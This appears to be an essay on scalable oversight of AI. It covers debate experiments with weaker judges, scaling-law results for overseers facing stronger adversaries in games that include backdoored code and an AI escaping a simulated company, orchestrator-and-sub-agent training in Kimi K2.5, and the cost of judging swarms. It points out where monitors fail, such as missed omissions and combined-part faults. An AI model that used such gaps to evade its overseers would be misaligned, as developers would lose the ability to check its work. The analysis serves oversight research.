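Whether a critique helps seems to depend on who writes it and who reads it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of recent models without training them. The stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second copy of it acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The paper compared this with letting the stronger model defend its own answer unopposed. Its score counted right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge couldn't do well by accepting everything.

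| Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

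In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. The gap between debater and judge in solving problems doesn't explain which pairs improved. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

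Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, and they rejected almost no additional correct ones. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. A developer could save compute by skipping the rebuttals, at least when the judge is strong enough to check the critique.

People may gain more from debates than weaker models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments, with 507 participants in total, on little-known scientific and technical topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements in three turns each of at most 100 words, so a person can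 read a debate in under two and a half minutes.

The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which is not much better than the 50% that guessing would give. Accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer. Groups that used weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

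### A gap measured in ability

These experiments vary in how far the judge lags behind the debaters, but none measures how quickly oversight fails as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this with Elo ratings in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They then had 14 models play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, faces an adversary, Houdini. They gave each model one rating as Guard and another as Houdini, and fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability.

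| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success when Houdini is 400 points stronger in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest figure, but it is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The figures are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points (1,103 to 1,377), and all the models are well behind today's.

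The success rates already assume that the Guard can bridge the gap in stages, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Whether this helps depends on the game. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides, and that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. It would then win half the time against a Houdini 400 points stronger. With one model halfway between them, the Guard would have to win two contests, with a 76% chance in each and a 58% chance of winning both. But if neither side has an advantage at equal ability, the Guard wins a direct contest 9% of the time and succeeds in two stages only 6% of the time.

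These calculations leave out compute because the ratings measure how well a model performs, not how long it thinks. Extra thinking would help a Guard only by raising its rating. Liu and colleagues' estimate doesn't establish that tenfold compute would close a 400-point gap here, because programming contests and Chatbot Arena use different rating scales, and the Guard would still need a way to recognise its best attempt. In the debate game, the debaters' ratings barely changed as their general ability rose, while the judge's improved. If that pattern holds for stronger models, developers have more to gain from a better judge than from a weaker debater.

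## Models that divide their own work among sub-agents

Christiano's amplification needs an overseer stronger than the policy, whereas debate can work with a weaker judge. The overseer in amplification gets its strength by splitting a hard question among many copies of the model, while the policy answers alone and quickly. Developers now train policies to split their own tasks among copies of themselves, so the policy uses the same method that was meant to make the overseer stronger.

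### How Kimi K2.5 splits a task

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model trained to divide its work among sub-agents. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), no other company has been as open about this kind of training, but Moonshot has not published enough detail for anyone to reproduce it.

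One copy of the model, called the orchestrator, receives the user's request. Besides the usual tools for searching the web, opening pages and running code, it has two tools for managing other copies. One creates a sub-agent with a name and a written role, and the other sends a sub-agent a written task. The orchestrator decides how many sub-agents to create and can start many at once. Each sub-agent works separately and returns a single message.

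In Moonshot's demonstration, a user supplied 32 recordings of a video game, 24 hours in all, and asked for a web page with a timeline of events. The orchestrator checked the file sizes and created one sub-agent per recording. Each sub-agent extracted images from its video and saved notes on the main events. The orchestrator then read the 32 sets of notes, created nine more sub-agents to make short clips, and built the page.

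Moonshot measures this work in steps, each a tool call or other interaction. On BrowseComp, a test of hard research questions on the web, it allowed the orchestrator 15 steps and each sub-agent 100. Kimi, the company's product site, lists a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps for a whole run. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* lists 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6, whose orchestrator still takes only 15 steps. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.

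### What Moonshot rewarded

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The sub-agents were earlier versions of the model with fixed weights, and Moonshot treated their messages like any other tool results during training. Training all of them together would have made it hard to assign credit, because the final answer can be right when some sub-agents did bad work, or wrong when most did good work. For efficiency, Moonshot started with small sub-agents and moved to larger ones later.

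The reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (credit for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (credit for subtasks that finish) + score for the final result

Without the first part, the orchestrator can settle into doing everything itself. But an orchestrator rewarded for creating sub-agents may create many of them without dividing the task usefully, so the second part rewards finished subtasks. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so by the end the reward depended only on the final result.

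Moonshot also limited how long an episode could take, using a measure it calls critical steps:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start ten sub-agents, nine of which take 15 steps and one of which takes 40. The sub-agents take 175 steps in total, but the stage counts as 41 steps. Splitting the slowest task would lower the count, while adding an eleventh sub-agent that takes 15 steps would leave it unchanged.

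This kind of limit caps the policy's time but not its compute. If a developer set the overseer's budget by how long the episode took, the compute ratio k would fall whenever the policy learned to run more sub-agents in parallel.

Other designs do penalize compute use. *E3-Orch* (2026) and *COLLATOR* (2026) both train an orchestrator with a reward that falls as the other agents use more compute. *Parason* (2026) penalizes time, much as Moonshot's limit does, but within a single model. The model learns to split its reasoning into parallel branches and gets a higher reward for a correct answer when the longest path is short.

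### Speed and score

On WideSearch, where an agent must collect many facts from many web pages, the K2.5 swarm scored 79.0% and a single K2.5 agent 72.7%. The swarm reached a given score in a third of the single agent's time, falling to less than a quarter at the highest scores. On a set of tasks that Moonshot designed to favor splitting up the work, the swarm scored 58.3% and the single agent 41.6%.

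On BrowseComp the swarm scored 78.4% and a single agent 60.6%, but much of that gap came from the single agent's history growing too long. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and Moonshot counted an attempt as a failure if the agent's history exceeded that limit. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, so splitting the work added 3.5 points.

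Moonshot doesn't report how many tokens either system used, so some of the remaining gain may come from using more. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) warn in *s3* that a swarm can look better just because it runs more agents. If ten independent agents each succeed 20% of the time, at least one succeeds 89% of the time. Jha and colleagues therefore compared teams of four or more small models with the same number of independent copies, at equal token limits. When the task was to find the exit from a branching maze, teams that had learned to share their findings beat the independent copies by up to 9.4 percentage points. So dividing work among agents can help beyond the effect of extra compute, at least for very small models in a maze.

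More sub-agents don't always help. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time. On five of the eight kinds of task, spending more money did not reliably improve results. The orchestrators were better at dividing up tasks and assigning the parts than at combining the results.

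### What a larger budget buys

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, measured how results change as a system of this kind gets more compute. The team, from Meta, used existing models without further training. A controller received a fixed number of model calls and divided them between its own deliberation and the workers who did the task. It worked in a repeating cycle of four stages:

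1. It reviewed what the workers had produced.
2. It listed possible next tasks.
3. It weighed them against the remaining budget.
4. It wrote instructions for the next workers and chose which earlier results each would see.

In the comparison system, called direct control, the same model directed the same workers but chose each action in a single call that included the whole history. In ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks, an agent must rebuild a program by reading its documentation and running the original, without seeing the code. Scores are the average percentage of hidden tests that the rebuilt programs passed.

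| Model | Controller | 400 calls | 1,200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Four stages | 64.1% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Direct control | About 64% | 63.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | Four stages | 56.6% | 67.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | Direct control | 62.7% | 65.3% |

With a small budget, the four stages used up calls that the workers needed. With a large budget, they led in all 12 comparisons (four tests on each of three models), by about four points on average. Calls differ in length, so the same number of calls can use different amounts of compute.

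Under direct control, GPT-5.5 stopped after using about 18% of its 1,200 calls. An overseer that stopped this early would have a much lower k than its developer had budgeted for.

### A method on both sides

Splitting a task among copies of the model no longer gives the overseer a method that the policy lacks. Christiano's expert was supposed to consult the model thousands of times before deciding. K2.6 already takes up to 4,000 steps on a single request, and Jha and colleagues note that tens of thousands of agents worked on the Navier–Stokes proof. Small developers can train swarms too. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) describes an example training run that takes about five hours on two chips and costs roughly $50.

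If the overseer is a swarm of copies of the policy's model with the same compute, k is 1 and it can do about as well as the policy did. It can do better by using more compute. On ProgramBench, tripling the budget under four-stage control added 7.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 10.6 for Opus 4.8, or roughly 5 and 7 points per doubling. At that rate, an overseer with k = 10 would be about 15 to 22 points ahead of a policy with 1,200 calls. But nobody has tested budgets that large, and ProgramBench measures rebuilding programs, so the gain in judging programs could be quite different.

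The overseer may also split the work differently from the model. K2.5 learned whatever split raised its final score. If it divided a research question by source, the overseer could divide the finished answer by claim and give each claim to a checker that doesn't know which sub-agent found it. This may reveal mistakes that K2.5's split hid.

Researchers disagree about how well people can divide the work for agents. Jha and colleagues regard hand-designed organisations as fixed guesses that often break down, and found that agents trained on a shared reward learned to divide up a search by themselves. But in experiments by Dahal and colleagues, a controller with four stages designed by people beat a model that directed the work freely. The two setups also differed in other ways, including how much history the controller saw, so the stages may not explain the whole improvement. In Christiano's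 scheme, the model also learns what matters in an answer from the person's choice of subquestions. An orchestrator can't learn this from its score on a web-search test.

### What the overseer can read

Splitting work among sub-agents leaves a written record, because the orchestrator gives each sub-agent a role and a task in words, and each replies in words. If 100 sub-agents share 1,500 steps, the policy takes about 15 steps between readable messages. Finnveden suggested a similar measure, which is how much compute a model uses before its reasoning has to pass through something a person can read.

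A developer can also keep each sub-agent's full log, even though the orchestrator sees only the sub-agent's message. The log shows which pages the sub-agent opened, so an overseer could find the source of a copied passage without comparing it with everything ever written. The overseer in Christiano's painting example lacked this information. The log doesn't help if the sub-agent remembered the passage from training.

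Dahal and colleagues built a system that records which earlier results each worker received, so an overseer can trace a mistake back to the work it came from. The record misses some influence between workers, because those that write code can also affect each other by changing files.

In these experiments, the controller judged the workers' answers better than the workers did. On olympiad proofs, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in every role, the workers' stated confidence ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while the controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time. The difference was smaller with the other two models. This is encouraging for an overseer made of copies of the policy, since a fresh copy can apparently find faults that the writer misses. But the controller is part of the policy, and it makes these judgements before anyone outside sees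 the answer. On chess problems, further checking seems to have led it to drop answers that were already right.

### The cost of judging one swarm

Moonshot doesn't publish how many tokens a swarm run uses, so this estimate starts from the number of steps. If each step writes 1,000 tokens, a run at K2.5's stated maximum of 1,500 steps writes 1.5 million tokens, about 60 times what K2.5 writes for one 2025 AIME problem. K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so at two operations per parameter, writing them takes about 10¹⁷ operations. Reading web pages adds to this, possibly several times over, but it raises the policy's and the overseer's compute alike if both work in the same way.

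The table shows what an overseer would need if judging is allowed to add 20% to the policy's compute, so the judged share q is 20% divided by k. The last two rows assume a training budget of 10¹² tokens, as in the earlier examples, which is enough for about 667,000 such episodes.

| | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's steps per judged episode | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Overseer's tokens per judged episode | 1.5 million | 15 million |
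| Judged share for 20% overhead | 20% | 2% |
| Judged episodes | 133,000 | 13,300 |
| Sub-agent reports in those episodes | 13.3 million | 1.33 million |

If half of the 20% has to cover slower learning, as in Christiano's own example, the judged shares halve to 10% and 1%.

### One verdict or a hundred

The last row of the table suggests a way around the shortage of verdicts. By the end of its training, K2.5's orchestrator received one score for an entire episode. An overseer that checks each sub-agent's work separately could return 100 verdicts on the same episode, and with k = 10 it could still use 150 steps to check each sub-agent's 15 steps.

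DeepSeek gave up scoring individual reasoning steps partly because the steps were hard to separate. An orchestrator that assigns work to sub-agents has already separated the steps, and researchers are beginning to use this in training. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) points out that an orchestrator normally gets feedback from a sub-agent only after dozens of steps, and a reward only after several sub-agents have finished. The paper uses the sub-agents' feedback as an extra training signal for the orchestrator. *COLLATOR* supplements the score for the whole plan with comparisons of its individual parts.

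Splitting the work doesn't make an intermediate result easier to judge, or a model that scores the parts harder to exploit. Separate scores can also discourage cooperation. When Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent for its own success instead of the team's, the agents had less reason to help each other, and the teams did worse. They avoided the problem by giving every token a team wrote the same credit, so one verdict again covered up to 32,768 tokens of work by four agents. A developer who trains only the orchestrator, as Moonshot did, could probably use verdicts on the parts without making the sub-agents less cooperative.

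### Checking while the policy waits

A large k doesn't have to mean a long wait. Suppose the orchestrator starts its 100 sub-agents in ten batches of ten, because each batch depends on what the last one found. If every sub-agent takes 15 steps, the episode lasts 10 × (1 + 15) = 160 critical steps. The overseer can then check all the logs at once, because they already exist. With k = 10, it can assign ten checkers to each sub-agent's log. If each checker takes 15 steps, all 1,000 finish in about a tenth of the time the policy took.

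The overseer would briefly run 1,000 copies where the policy ran ten. Because it judges only 2% of episodes, it would still use a fifth as many chips as the policy on average, as long as the developer can spread the checks out.

Checking each part separately works best for mistakes within a single part, and it misses omissions. If a sub-agent asked to list every clinical trial of a drug returns 40 genuine trials but overlooks two, 40 checkers can confirm the entries, but none will find the missing two without repeating the search.

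It also misses faults that arise only when the parts are combined. Comparing every pair of the 100 reports takes 4,950 comparisons, which is about 3.3 times the policy's compute if each takes one step. Comparing every group of three takes 161,700, more than a hundred times the policy's compute. One checker could read all 100 reports together with little compute, but this resembles the combining step, where the orchestrators tested by Gao and colleagues were weakest.

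Some checking can't run in parallel. In the experiments by Dahal and colleagues, the controller that did better with a larger budget had later workers that built much more on earlier results. An overseer that follows one suspicious result to the next has to wait for each answer, as the policy did.

The policy can also run checks in parallel. Before it answers, it could run one more stage of them, which under Moonshot's measure would add 16 critical steps to the 160 no matter how many checkers it used. The overseer's checkers would then differ from the policy's mainly in who instructs them and what the developer rewards them for.
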